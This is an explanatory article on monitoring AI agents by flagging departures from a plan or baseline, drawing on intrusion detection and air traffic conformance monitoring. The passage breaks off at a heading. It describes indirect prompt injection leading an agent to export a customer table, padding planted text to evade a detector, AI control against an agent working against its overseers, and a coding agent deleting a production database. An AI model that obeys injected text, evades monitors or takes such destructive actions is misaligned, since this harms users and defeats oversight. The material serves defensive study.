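# Context-free anomaly flagging as a monitor for the actions of AI agents

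## What does it mean to flag an action without understanding it?

Context-free anomaly flagging is a way of monitoring AI agents. An AI agent is a system, today usually built around a large language model, that pursues a task by taking a series of actions through software tools, such as reading files, querying databases, sending messages and running code. A monitor is a program that checks those actions, either as they happen or afterwards. A context-free monitor only compares each action with a plan or with past behaviour and flags it if it departs from them, without trying to work out the agent's goal. Computer security researchers have worked on this idea since the 1980s as a defence against break-ins.

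Agents need this kind of monitoring because their mistakes have direct effects. Unlike a chatbot's bad paragraph, which a reader can ignore, an e-mail sent by an agent can't be taken back. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* ties the need for monitoring to the stakes of an agent's actions, how easily they can be reversed, and how much freedom the agent's design allows. The practice is still new. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), shared infrastructure for detecting harmful behaviour by agents lags behind infrastructure for identifying agents, and most monitoring tools still operate within individual systems.

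Suppose a company uses an agent to answer its customer-support email. For each message, the agent looks up the sender's record in the customer database, checks the order and sends a reply. Each of these actions is a tool call, which *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) represents as the tool's name, the arguments the agent passed to it and the output it returned. The full record of the agent's actions on one task is a run (many papers say "trajectory"). In a run that began with a complaint about a late parcel, the agent requests all 200,000 rows of the customer table and saves them to a file.

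The export has several possible explanations. The complaint may have carried hidden instructions, an attack known as indirect prompt injection, in which text planted in the material an agent reads redirects it toward somebody else's goal. The agent may have made a mistake. Or an administrator may have asked for a backup through the support inbox. A context-free monitor flags the export in all these cases because earlier runs fetched one row or a handful, and this run fetched 200,000. The example is invented, but OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks in Microsoft and Salesforce AI* (2026) records real leaks of a similar kind.

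### Reference, residual, threshold

A context-free monitor has a reference, a residual and a threshold. The reference describes what the agent is supposed to do or what it normally does. A departure from a list of steps declared or assigned beforehand is a plan deviation, and a departure from a baseline, a statistical picture of past behaviour, is a baseline deviation. The residual is the measured gap between observed and expected behaviour, and the monitor raises a flag when the residual reaches the threshold.

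For the support agent, the plan might read "look up the sender, check the order, reply", and the simplest residual would be the number of tool calls that have no place in it. The export is one such call. With a baseline the residual takes a little more work, because behaviour has many measurable sides. Kumar and Spafford (1994), in *An Application of Pattern Matching in Intrusion Detection*, describe the classic recipe for human computer users. The monitor keeps a profile of several measures, gives each an abnormality value S, and combines them into one number:

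a₁S₁² + a₂S₂² + … + aₙSₙ², with every weight a greater than zero.

For the agent, S₁ could stand for the number of rows it fetched, S₂ for the number of different tools it used, and S₃ for the length of the run. Squaring the values lets one very abnormal measure outweigh several mildly odd ones. This suits the export well, because that run may look ordinary apart from its row count.

Newer systems learn the reference instead of having someone choose the measures. *Context-Aware Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection in Maritime Surveillance* (2026) applies this to ships. An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses its input and then rebuilds it, and one trained on ordinary traffic rebuilds ordinary tracks more accurately than strange ones. The residual is the squared difference between a stretch of a ship's real track and the rebuilt version. The threshold is the average residual in the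 training data plus five standard deviations (a measure of how widely values spread around their average). The "context" in the title determines which kind of normal traffic a track is compared with. The calculation uses no information about why the ship is where it is, so the method is still context-free in the sense used here.

Nothing in the data settles where the threshold should go. *Should I Raise The Red Flag?* (2019) starts from a textbook definition by the statistician Hawkins, in which an outlier deviates "so much from the other observations as to arouse suspicions", but the definition doesn't specify how much is enough. Gates and Taylor (2006), in *Challenging the Anomaly Detection Paradigm*, leave the choice to the user and offer two standard deviations as an example. If harmless residuals followed a normal distribution, about one in 44 would be more than two standard deviations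 above the average, and about one in 3.5 million would be more than five above it. Real behaviour rarely follows that distribution so far from the average, so the second figure is probably optimistic.

A flag becomes an alarm when someone asks a person to respond to it. A flag can also trigger an automatic response. *TrajAD* (2026) describes a checker that halts the agent before its next step once it finds an anomaly. Abbasi and colleagues study a slower monitor that scores each finished run and sends the flagged ones to an analyst. In the customer table example, the first design would stop the leak, while the second would report it after the run had finished.

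### How little context is "context-free"?

A semantic monitor, by contrast, is usually a language model that reads the task and the actions and judges what they mean. One example is AlignmentCheck, which Meta released and Abbasi and colleagues tested. A language model receives the task in the user's words and a list of the steps taken so far, then decides whether the newest step serves some aim other than the user's. For the support agent, it would have to decide whether a complaint about a parcel could require the whole customer table. Such a monitor relies on the meaning of words. When Abbasi and colleagues masked every tool name, AlignmentCheck got worse at telling attacked runs from harmless ones.

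The detectors in that study fall at several points between counting an agent's actions and judging them. The simplest uses ten features that don't identify specific tools, including the length of the run, the variety of tools and the average length of their outputs. Another adds a count of how often the agent called each known tool. A third uses the order of the calls. A fourth turns the full text of each step, including arguments and outputs, into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Even the simplest detector depends partly on meaning, because one of its ten features is the share of "write-like" calls, and somebody had to decide which calls those are.

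Reading content can greatly improve detection. In *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, Zavrak (2026) trained the same kind of classifier twice. One version used only metadata (the tool's name, a numerical fingerprint of the arguments and the length of the response), and the other used embeddings of the arguments and responses. AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen attacked run higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5. On tasks absent from the training data, the metadata version reached an AUROC of 0.64 and the content version 0.89. The attacks in the data mostly changed what the calls contained without changing their outward shape. The classifiers in both studies learned from labelled attacks as well as harmless runs, so they had more information than a pure baseline would.

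Trajectory Guard (Advani, 2026), a detector for agents' plans, is close to the semantic end. It measures whether the order of steps looks like a well-formed plan and how far the plan is from the task. In one test case, a telecom plan about roaming charges and a phone upgrade includes a search for new applications to download. Each step is reasonable alone, but the mismatch with the task reveals the anomaly. The detector still works by comparing a distance with a threshold, and it does not infer the agent's intent.

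Ranking all these monitors by how much they read doesn't work. In the tests by Abbasi and colleagues, AlignmentCheck saw no tool outputs, while a simple classifier based on word frequencies saw everything. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) treats what a monitor sees and whether it judges the conversation or the agent's action as separate design choices. The distinction that matters here is between measuring a difference and judging a purpose. A monitor is context-free if someone can state its flag in full as a difference, such as one row expected and 200,000 observed.

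### Rates, and what they are rates of

Four quantities describe how well any monitor does. The detection rate is the share of dangerous cases that it flags. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Precision is the share of its flags that point to a dangerous case. The base rate is the share of all cases that are dangerous before any monitor has looked. (Machine-learning papers usually call the detection rate "recall" or "true-positive rate", and the false alarm rate "false-positive rate".)

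People often confuse the false alarm rate with precision because both seem to measure how often the monitor is wrong. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless actions that get flagged, while precision is the share of flags that are correct. The person on duty sees only the flags and so experiences precision, which depends on the base rate. When danger is rare enough, most flags are false even if the false alarm rate sounds small. Low precision leads to alarm fatigue, in which people who receive many alarms that need no action respond more slowly, more weakly or not at all.

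Attacks and anomalies are far more common in tests of agent detectors than in real use. In the eleven evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues audited, they made up between 16% and 86% of the mixed test sets. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of its internal coding runs over five months and got about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, many of them from deliberate tests, and no alerts at the highest severity level from real use.

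What counts as a case also matters. A monitor can score single tool calls or whole runs, and a rate per call is a poor guide to the rate per run. AlignmentCheck's released rule flags a run if it flags any step in it, so a long run has more chances to be flagged than a short one. Gates and Taylor had this problem with older research. They could not tell whether one system's reported false alarm rates of 4% and 14% referred to packets of data, sessions or something else, so they could not say how bad the rates were.

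### Unusual and dangerous

A flag means that an action is unusual, but the overseer wants to know whether it is dangerous. Kumar and Spafford listed the four ways these properties can combine for computer break-ins, and noted that each has a nonzero probability. Here are the same four for the support agent.

| | Harmless | Dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| **Usual** | It looks up one customer's order and answers a question about delivery. | It looks up one customer's address and sends it to a stranger posing as that customer. |
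| **Unusual** | It fetches 4,000 records because a product recall obliges the company to warn every buyer. | It exports the whole customer table to an outside address. |

A context-free monitor flags unusual actions, whether or not they are dangerous. Moving the threshold changes which actions count as unusual, but it doesn't separate the dangerous ones from the harmless ones. The method therefore works only to the extent that unusual actions and dangerous actions overlap, and refining the residual doesn't remove that limit.

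The founding assumption that harmful and abnormal actions overlap comes from the computer scientist Dorothy Denning, who wrote in 1987 that exploiting a system's weaknesses "involves abnormal use of the system" (quoted in COAST's *Intrusion Classification*). Kumar and Spafford reason that an outsider who breaks into an account doesn't know how its owner normally behaves, and so will probably behave differently. Sometimes the overlap is obvious. ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took* describes how a coding agent deleted the entire production database of PocketOS, a firm that makes car-rental software, which anyone could recognize as odd without knowing the agent's reasons.

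Gates and Taylor pointed out that the assumption combines two claims: that attacks are anomalous, and that anomalous activity is malicious. Either claim can be false on its own. They challenge the first with data from a day at the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory when outsiders probing for weak points made about 8 million connection attempts, more than double the number of incoming connections that succeeded. Attacks were therefore the normal traffic that day, if probing counts as an attack. They challenge the second with a study that sorted anomalies in network traffic into eight classes, only four of which could be attacks. The others included outages and surges of legitimate visitors.

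Unusual and dangerous actions are not always the same, because an action is unusual if it departs from past behaviour, whereas somebody's policy determines whether it is dangerous. In Gates and Taylor's example, a military site may forbid file-sharing traffic and a university may ignore it, even when the traffic is identical.

### AI control and the problem of the trusted judge

AI control aims to make an AI system safe to use even if it is working against its overseers. This makes semantic monitoring awkward, because a judge that can follow what a strong agent is doing is usually another strong language model, perhaps a close relative of the agent, and anyone who distrusts the agent has some reason to distrust the judge too. The judge also reads text that the agent wrote, which may be an attempt to persuade it. A rule that counts rows has no goals and cannot be persuaded, and an engineer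 can inspect all of it. It is also cheap to run. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) notes that having a language model audit every action is expensive, and proposes simple rules to choose which actions the model inspects.

Flagging actions without understanding them has limits. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) class anomaly detection as passive oversight, in which nobody watches continuously and the person who gets an alert still needs some way to intervene. They also think it is far from clear that anyone can ever robustly control the most advanced AI systems. Kumar and Spafford expect overlap because a burglar doesn't know the household. That reasoning fits an untrusted agent badly, since the agent may have done the routine job thousands of times.

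A monitor that works without a trusted judge can still be easy to fool. One of the detectors that Abbasi and colleagues trained on tool counts and run statistics relied on the length of tool outputs. An attacker who plants text in those outputs can change their length at will. Adding 1,200 characters of padding to the planted text cut the detection rate from 77% to 3%, though the researchers did not test whether the padded attacks still worked on the agent.

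## How do air traffic controllers detect an aircraft that leaves its cleared route?

Air traffic control relies on monitoring for deviations from a plan, and the pilots being monitored usually aren't trying to deceive the monitor. The plan is the clearance, a controller's permission to fly a certain route, heading, altitude or speed. Controllers issue a clearance after working out that it keeps the aircraft safely apart from others, so an aircraft that departs from it may be flying into another aircraft's path. Checking that aircraft keep to their clearances is usually called conformance monitoring. Controllers used to do this by eye, comparing radar positions with assigned paths in between planning traffic and giving instructions, but software now does part of the comparison.

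Reynolds and Hansman (2003), in *Investigating Conformance Monitoring Issues in Air Traffic Control Using Fault Detection Approaches*, treat an aircraft's departure from its clearance as a fault in a machine, so that they can use the methods engineers use to find failures in engines and power stations. Most tools flagged an aircraft once it was a fixed distance from its route, but for all but one of those tools, they could find little published analysis to support the distance chosen.

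### From clearance to flag

Their framework starts with the conformance basis, which is whatever the aircraft is supposed to be following at a given moment. It is usually a path, but it can also be a region the aircraft must stay inside or outside, such as a military zone.

The monitor then needs observed states, which are measurements of what the aircraft is doing. Long-range radar gives a position about every 12 seconds, and the aircraft's transponder reports its altitude. The ground computer estimates heading and speed from successive positions, so these estimates lag behind the aircraft's actual motion. Aircraft that broadcast their own data can supply an accurate heading, a roll angle (how steeply the wings are banked) and the heading that the autopilot is steering towards.

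The comparison also needs a model of expected behaviour. In the simplest model, the aircraft flies exactly along its route, with its heading corrected for wind and its wings level. This works well enough for straight flight, but it is wrong at turns, even for an aircraft that is following its route correctly, because the modelled heading changes instantly. It also makes no allowance for an aircraft that has strayed and is coming back. More detailed models describe how an aircraft rolls into a turn or rejoins its path, but a model tuned to one manoeuvre may fit another badly.

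For the residual, Reynolds and Hansman usually average the differences:

CR = (1/n) × Σ |observed − expected| / 2σ

Here n is the number of measurements, and σ is the standard deviation of each measurement's error during normal flight. Dividing by 2σ puts miles and degrees on a common scale. If the errors follow a normal distribution, about 95% of ordinary readings lie within 2σ, so a residual of 1 means the measurements are, on average, at the edge of their ordinary range. The decision rule compares the residual with a threshold.

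Combining the differences into a single residual loses information. In one test flight, the residual was exactly the same when the aircraft was leaving its route as when it was later returning. A monitor can tell these cases apart by keeping the differences separate or by tracking whether the residual is growing or shrinking.

Once there is a flag, a further step called intent inference tries to work out which path the aircraft is following instead.

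### A ten-degree turn

Suppose an airliner cruising at 480 knots (nautical miles an hour) turns 10 degrees off its route. Its sideways speed is 480 × sin 10°, or about 83 knots, which is 1.4 nautical miles a minute. A monitor that flags any aircraft more than 1 mile from its route will fire after about 43 seconds. The turn itself takes a little time, and at 1.5 degrees a second it adds about three seconds to that figure. Leaving the turn aside, the delay is

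t = d / (v sin θ)

for a threshold distance d, a speed v and a turn of θ degrees. Doubling the threshold doubles the delay. Shallow turns are much slower to show up: at 2 degrees, the same airliner needs more than three and a half minutes to drift a mile.

Heading gives earlier warning than position because it changes before the aircraft has moved far from its route. If the monitor keeps its 1-mile allowance for position, adds a 5-degree allowance for heading, and averages the two terms as in the formula above, it fires between six and seven seconds after the turn begins, compared with about 46 seconds for position alone. When the turn is complete, the heading term is 10/5 = 2 and the position term is only about 0.08, so the average is 1.04.

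Averaging can also make detection slower. If the airliner turns by only 4 degrees, the heading term stays at 0.8, so the aircraft has to drift 1.2 miles before the residual reaches 1. That takes about 129 seconds, whereas the plain 1-mile rule would fire after about 108. A designer could avoid this delay by giving each measurement its own threshold, but this would create more ways to raise a false alarm.

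How often noise causes false alarms depends on where the heading comes from. On the test flight described below, 2σ for heading error was 1.12 degrees in the aircraft's own data and 4.67 degrees in the estimates from radar. A rule that flags any heading error above 5 degrees would almost never fire by chance on the aircraft's data. If the radar errors were independent and normally distributed, about 3% of ordinary radar readings would exceed 5 degrees. With a reading every 12 seconds, that is around ten false alarms an hour for each aircraft.

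### What the flight tests measured

Reynolds and Hansman tested their method on recordings from a Boeing 737-400 that flew over the north-western United States in early 2003. The crew followed the assigned route for about ten minutes, turned left by 10 degrees until they were about 3 nautical miles off it, and then returned to it. Instruments on board recorded the flight once a second, and ground radar recorded it every 12 seconds.

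For every possible threshold, the researchers measured the false alarm rate, which is the share of readings above the threshold during the ten minutes of normal flight, and the detection time, which runs from the start of the turn to the first reading above the threshold. A lower threshold detects the turn sooner but also flags more of the ordinary wobble, so each set of measurements gives a curve of false alarms against delay.

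At thresholds that produced few false alarms, the turn could be detected in 5 to 15 seconds from the aircraft's own data and in 60 to 85 seconds from radar data. Much of the difference comes from noise in the radar data. In normal flight, 2σ for sideways position was 0.05 nautical miles in the onboard data and 0.75 in the radar data, so a radar monitor needs a threshold many times wider, which the aircraft takes longer to cross. Radar's slower updates add to the delay. Monitoring heading and roll shortened detection further, because neither should change on a straight route.

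This was an easy case, with one aircraft on autopilot making a clean turn at a known moment. The false alarm figures also come from only ten minutes of normal flight, the same ten minutes that supplied the values of σ. That is about 50 radar readings, so a threshold that none of them crossed could still have a false alarm rate of several per cent. A control centre monitoring many aircraft all day needs a much lower rate, and the researchers warn that frequent false alarms could make users lose trust in a tool.

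*Conformance Monitoring Approaches in Current and Future Air Traffic Control Environments* (Reynolds and Hansman, 2002) describes an earlier simulation that separates the contribution of each measurement. The simulated aircraft flew straight on at a waypoint (a named point on the route) where it should have turned.

| Measurements in the residual | Time to detect the missed turn |
|---|---|
| Position | 23 seconds |
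| Position and direction of travel | 8 seconds |
| Position, direction of travel and roll | 4 seconds |
| Position and the autopilot's target direction | within 1 second |

Direction and roll were noisy, which increased the risk of false alarms. The autopilot's target had almost no noise because it is a setting rather than a measurement of a moving aircraft. Its weakness is that the monitor needs the correct time for the turn, and pilots and autopilots vary in when they begin turning.

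An aircraft in normal cruise holds its altitude so closely that even a small departure stands out. During more than three hours of cruise, the 737's altimeter stayed within 50 feet of the assigned level, with a standard deviation of 6.9 feet. To test detection, the researchers took an ordinary descent from the recordings and treated it as uncleared. The aircraft's own data revealed the deviation after 8 seconds. Transponder reports, which round altitude to the nearest 100 feet, took 22 seconds, and by then the aircraft had dropped 700 feet. Controllers at the time kept aircraft 1,000 or 2,000 feet apart vertically. The descent counted as a deviation only because the researchers had changed the plan, since the recording itself was of a normal flight.

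### Turns, climbs and descents

Monitoring works best when the aircraft has the fewest manoeuvres to make, because a monitor has to tolerate variation between correctly flown turns. At one waypoint, the 737 turned properly on both test flights but followed visibly different paths. With the simplest model of expected behaviour, Reynolds and Hansman needed a threshold about ten times wider at the turn than on the straight to avoid false alarms. When they replaced the sharp corner in the model with a circular arc, a threshold about three times wider was enough.

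Wider thresholds delay detection. The researchers took a turn from the flight data and compared it with a made-up plan whose heading differed by 10 degrees. Even with the better model, this error took longer to detect than a 10-degree error on a straight stretch. Heading and roll, which had been so useful before, now helped less and sometimes made detection worse, because the model could not predict them well during a turn.

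Climbs and descents are even harder to monitor. The path depends on the aircraft's weight, the wind, the temperature and which of up to 14 vertical autopilot modes is active. Controllers also often let pilots choose when to descend. In one test flight, the ground computer had the new assigned altitude, 11,000 feet below the aircraft, about five minutes before the aircraft started down. The main American system, the Host Computer System, therefore did not check altitude during climbs and descents.

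A monitor can get around the problem by comparing plans before comparing behaviour. If an aircraft broadcasts the route programmed into its flight computer, the monitor can detect a wrong waypoint long before the aircraft reaches the turn. Where only movement data is available, Reynolds and Hansman advise against air traffic procedures that depend on quick detection at turns, unless strict rules make every aircraft turn in the same way.

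### What the tools check

In 2003, Reynolds and Hansman reviewed tools that mostly compared an aircraft's position and altitude with its flight plan. They calculated how long each tool would take to flag a 10-degree turn from a straight route, assuming a speed of 425 knots, or a landing speed of 140 knots for the runway monitor.

| Tool | Use in 2003 | Sideways distance allowed | Time to flag |
|---|---|---|---|
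| Precision Runway Monitor | Parallel runways in the US | 700 feet | 25 seconds |
| Flight Progress Monitor | Research tool at Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation | 1 nautical mile | 50 seconds |
| User Request Evaluation Tool | US control centres | 2.5 nautical miles | 125 seconds |
| Canadian Automated Air Traffic System | Canada | 4 nautical miles | 200 seconds |
| NarSim | Dutch research simulator | 7.5 nautical miles | 360 seconds |
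| Host Computer System | US control centres | 8 nautical miles | 390 seconds |

The range is wide because the tools do different jobs. The Host Computer System checked position mainly to match radar returns with flight plans, and its flag was a small change on the controller's screen, from a diamond to a triangle. Eurocontrol's tool put three nested tubes around the planned path. The inner tube allowed for ordinary navigation error, the middle one marked the agreed limits, and the outer one marked the point beyond which the aircraft needed a new plan. This let a controller watch a straying aircraft before having to act.

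The Precision Runway Monitor is the only tool whose designers published a full argument for their threshold. It covers aircraft landing side by side on runways as little as 3,400 feet apart, with a forbidden strip of airspace between the two approach paths. The designers worked back from the time needed to prevent an accident to the size of deviation they could allow. They recorded more than 4,000 landings at Memphis to see how far aircraft normally wander, and measured how long controllers take to react, how long a radio instruction takes, how often other calls block the frequency and how quickly pilots respond. They then repeatedly simulated one aircraft veering 30 degrees towards the other, drawing values from all these distributions, and chose the radar, the runway spacing and the size of the strip to keep the risk of collision below 4 in 100 million per pair of landings.

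Later researchers tried to avoid fixed distances. In a 2013 conference paper, *An Adaptive Time Series Framework for Aircraft 4D Trajectory Conformance Monitoring*, Kopsaftopoulos and Fassois proposed a monitor that learns the pattern of each aircraft's small departures from its plan. It predicts the next departure from the previous 18 readings and keeps updating the prediction formula, giving older readings less weight. For sideways position, a reading loses half its weight after about 16 steps. The monitor raises a flag when the spread of the last eight prediction errors, or residuals, exceeds a limit, a technique from quality control.

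In one simulation, a Boeing 737 in moderate turbulence turned 3.5 degrees off course after 436 seconds, and the flag came almost at once. The aircraft did not cross its permitted margin of 1.49 nautical miles until 650 seconds, so a fixed threshold at that margin would have been more than three and a half minutes slower.

This monitor combines the two kinds of deviation. It measures the gap between the aircraft and its plan and checks whether that gap is behaving as it did a moment ago, so it can flag an aircraft that is still well within its margin. It also reacts to severe turbulence and equipment failures, which makes its flag a weaker sign that the aircraft is on the wrong path. A slow enough drift might escape it, because the formula would adapt to the drift. Kopsaftopoulos and Fassois pair it with a second check, which forecasts the aircraft's position and tests whether it will go outside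 its margin. In the simulation, the forecast extended two minutes ahead.

### When the computer has an old plan

All of this depends on the monitor having the right plan. Pilots and controllers agree on the plan and on any changes to it. If a controller offers a shortcut and the pilot accepts, the shortcut becomes the cleared route, and flying it is no longer a deviation. But the ground computer has the new route only if somebody types it in.

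Controllers often did not enter spoken route changes into the computer. Reynolds and Hansman cite observations at several American control centres in 1997 and 1999, in which as many as 70 to 80% of these changes had no matching entry. Aircraft that were following their instructions were often more than 4 nautical miles from the route on file. One of the 737's test flights strayed as much as 40 miles from its filed route, apparently because a controller had let it skip a waypoint and remembered the change without entering it. After take-off, when controllers steer aircraft with a quick series of spoken headings, the distance from the filed route reached 12 miles.

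The controllers had sensible reasons for not recording every change, since they were busy and most of the unrecorded changes probably affected only their own sector. A controller who remembers the short cut can still monitor the aircraft well, but the software has no record of it and may raise a false alarm.

This is one reason many tools allowed such large deviations. For the airliner in the earlier example, moving the threshold from 1 mile to 8 raises the detection time from 43 seconds to nearly six minutes. Better radar would not shorten that time much if the plan on file were still wrong. Reynolds and Hansman conclude that designers of future systems may need to put as much effort into keeping the recorded clearance current as into measuring the aircraft. The Canadian system helped with this by giving controllers menus for entering changes quickly.

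### After the flag

A flag doesn't show where the aircraft is going, and a controller needs at least a guess to keep other aircraft out of its way. The framework therefore tries several possible paths and computes a residual for each.

Reynolds and Hansman demonstrated this with a simulated flight from New York to Boston that made its one planned turn 60 seconds late, as might happen if a pilot selected the wrong autopilot mode and then noticed the mistake. They tested four paths: the assigned route, a direct line to Boston, straight on past the turn, and a turn towards an imaginary high-security area. The method soon discarded the direct line because it fitted so badly. While the aircraft was overshooting the turn, the path straight on had the lowest residual. Once the aircraft turned, the assigned route became the best fit again, and the path to the high-security area became very unlikely.

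"Intent" here means the aircraft's target heading, planned path and destination, not the motive of whoever is flying it. A pilot who pressed the wrong button and a hijacker flying straight on would leave the same track for that minute, so they would get the same residuals. The method can also rank only the paths that someone thought to include.

A simpler way for controllers to find out is to ask the pilot over the radio, and they can usually believe the answer. The 2003 review mentions deviations caused by flying errors, instrument failures, unexpected winds, detours around storms and instructions that nobody had entered into the computer. None of these gives the pilot a reason to lie, and a pilot who has made a mistake will usually be glad to hear about it.

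Sometimes there is no time to ask why an aircraft has left its route. A flag is still enough to act on if some response is safe whatever the reason and causes little disruption. For example, when the runway monitor flags an aircraft veering towards the forbidden strip, the controller orders the *other* aircraft to break off its landing. That order is right whether the first pilot is confused, ill or malicious, and a false alarm causes only an aborted landing.

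Deliberate deviations are harder to detect because a hostile pilot can lie or stay silent. But an airliner can't reach a target away from its route without leaving the route, and it can only turn so fast. This protects only targets that require a deviation. A pilot who meant to attack something directly beneath the cleared route could stay on it until the final descent, and the monitor would have nothing to flag until then. An AI agent's actions may or may not be as hard to disguise as an airliner's departure from its route.

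## How is an AI agent's run compared with its plan, and how often do harmless runs depart from it?

An AI agent's run is a list of separate steps, such as "query database" and "send reply", so a monitor that checks a run against a plan has to compare two lists. Researchers who study business processes already do this with companies' records of how they handle orders and purchases. They call it conformance checking, and it can be applied to agents with little change. It is harder to find out how often agents depart from their plans while doing nothing wrong, and each of those departures could cause a false alarm.

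### Inserted steps and missing steps

*A Task Taxonomy for Conformance Checking* (Rehse, Grohs and colleagues, 2025) describes alignment as the standard technique. Alignment looks for the path through the plan that is closest to the run and lists the differences. An older technique, replay, follows the run through a diagram of the plan and notes where the diagram doesn't allow the next step. According to *Mining Insights from Weakly-Structured Event Data* (2019), a main weakness of replay is that it never produces a matching path through the plan, so it doesn't explain the run in the plan's terms.

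An alignment compares a run with its plan by matching their steps. Unmatched steps in the run are called inserted steps, and unmatched steps in the plan are called missing steps. Under the standard cost function given in *Computational Complexity of Alignments* (Schwanen and van der Aalst, 2026), each inserted or missing step adds 1 and each matched step adds 0. There are often several ways to align the same run and plan, and the method uses one with the lowest total.

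Suppose the customer-support agent has the plan "read ticket, query database, draft reply, send reply". In one harmless run it misspells the customer's name, has to query the database again, and then sends a stock answer without drafting a reply.

| Plan | Run | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| read ticket | read ticket | 0 |
| query database | query database | 0 |
| (nothing) | query database | 1 |
| draft reply | (nothing) | 1 |
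| send reply | send reply | 0 |

The total is 2. Two differences matter more in a run of four steps than in a run of four hundred, so analysts usually convert the cost into a score between 0 and 1, called fitness:

fitness = 1 − (cost of the best alignment) / (worst-case cost)

In the worst case, a run has nothing in common with the plan, so every step of the run counts as inserted and every step on the shortest path through the plan counts as missing. Here that comes to 4 + 4 = 8, so the fitness is 1 − 2/8 = 0.75.

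In another run the agent does all four planned steps in order but adds "export table" after the query, which copies the whole customer table. This is one deviation out of a worst case of 5 + 4 = 9, so the fitness is 1 − 1/9 = 0.89. That is a better score than the harmless run with the misspelt name gets, so any threshold that flags the export will also flag the harmless run.

Ignoring missing steps doesn't solve this. Schwanen and van der Aalst mention cost functions that assign a cost only to inserted steps. Under such a function, both runs cost 1 and the worst cases are 5 and 4, so the run with the export has a fitness of 0.80 and the harmless run 0.75. Giving the export a higher cost does work. If it costs 3, the fitness of that run drops to 1 − 3/11 = 0.73. Process analysts do something similar for milestones, steps that carry a very large penalty if the run omits them. The monitor is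 still context-free, since its flag is still a sum of differences, but somebody had to decide in advance that exports are more dangerous than queries.

The score also becomes less sensitive to a single extra step as runs get longer. If an agent follows a 40-step plan perfectly and adds one export, its fitness is 1 − 1/81, or about 0.99. An overseer worried about single harmful actions would do better to look at the list of inserted steps than at the score.

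How closely a run matches its plan depends on how the monitor labels the steps. If it labels them only by tool name, an agent that fetches all 200,000 rows with its ordinary "query database" tool counts as having followed the plan exactly and scores 1. Rehse and colleagues note that conformance checking has mostly dealt with the order of activities, although researchers have extended it to the data and resources a process uses.

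A plan can also leave some freedom. In an example from Rehse and colleagues, activity A comes first, then B and C in either order, then D, then either E or F. A run that does C before B conforms to this plan but would deviate from a strict list with B first. Allowing such variation removes some false alarms, but it makes the best alignment harder to find. Schwanen and van der Aalst prove that the problem is computationally hard for most of the richer kinds of model. For a short list like the support agent's, a computer solves it instantly.

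### Coding agents with a plan from their developers

The largest test of whether agents follow plans comes from Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*. They analysed 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, a program that lets a language model fix bugs in real software projects. They used it with four models: GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Devstral-small. The standard plan, which is part of the agent's instructions, has four phases:

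- navigation, in which the agent finds the relevant code
- reproduction, in which it writes a test that fails because of the bug
- patch, in which it changes the code
- validation, in which it tests the change

Nothing forces the agent to follow the plan. The researchers compared eight settings: the standard plan, no plan, a plan without reproduction, a plan without validation, a plan that also asked the agent to run the project's existing tests, a plan that asked for a summary at the end, a plan that put the patch before reproduction, and the standard plan with a reminder every five steps.

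A program assigned each action to a phase. To check it, two of the researchers labelled 320 actions by hand, and agreement was 0.99 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement. Labelling errors are therefore unlikely to explain much of the researchers' findings.

They score each run in three ways. Phase compliance is the share of planned phases that occur at least once. Order compliance looks at when each planned phase first occurs, finds the largest set of phases that started in the right order, and divides its size by the number of planned phases. Fidelity goes down when the agent does things outside the plan:

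fidelity = (planned phases) / (planned phases + other kinds of phase that occurred)

The overall score is the cube root of the three multiplied together.

In one published run, the agent spent steps 1 to 4 writing and rewriting a reproduction test before it had looked at the code. It navigated in steps 5 to 7, started editing at step 8 and started validating at step 10. The plan's order was navigation, reproduction, patching and validation, and these phases first occurred at steps 5, 1, 8 and 10. The longest increasing sequence, such as 1, 8, 10, contains three of the four numbers, so the order compliance is 3/4. Phase compliance is 1 because all four phases occurred. The agent failed to fix the bug. In another failed run, the agent went straight from navigation to a patch and submitted it, which gives a phase compliance of 0.5.

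These measures rank the two support runs in the same wrong order as fitness does, if each planned step counts as a phase. The export run has perfect phase and order compliance and a fidelity of 4/5, for an overall score of 0.93. The harmless run scores 0.75, 0.75 and 1, for an overall score of 0.83. (The repeated query costs nothing, because only the first occurrence counts.)

The export does score worse on fidelity alone. But fidelity counts kinds of phase, so once an agent has taken one action outside the plan, another with the same label doesn't change the score. Low fidelity was also common in good work. GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small often ran a project's existing tests, a step that wasn't in the standard plan but that Liu and colleagues consider useful.

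None of the four models followed the standard plan consistently. Devstral-small usually went through the phases in order but added others. GPT-5 mini usually skipped reproduction. DeepSeek-V3 did almost nothing outside the plan, with a fidelity of 0.99, but it often left out phases or changed their order. DeepSeek-R1 complied least. Departures remained common even when the agents got a reminder every five steps, as these average overall scores show.

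| Model | Runs that fixed the bug | Runs that did not |
|---|---|---|
| Devstral-small | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.71 | 0.42 |

These were ordinary bug-fixing tasks with no attacker involved, so the departures behind these averages would be false alarms for a security monitor. For three of the models, scores differ little between successful and failed runs. The exception is DeepSeek-R1, which was also prone to breaking down. When the researchers removed the reproduction step from its plan, it wrote tool calls as plain text in 349 cases, ran into repeated errors and stopped. A monitor would be right to flag those runs as abnormal, but they were malfunctions that posed no security threat.

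Compliance was also 13% lower on average on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of bugs that the models are less likely to have seen in training, though the comparison covers only 31 bugs. If the difference holds more widely, a threshold set on easy work would produce more false alarms when the agent's work got harder.

### Why agents leave the plan

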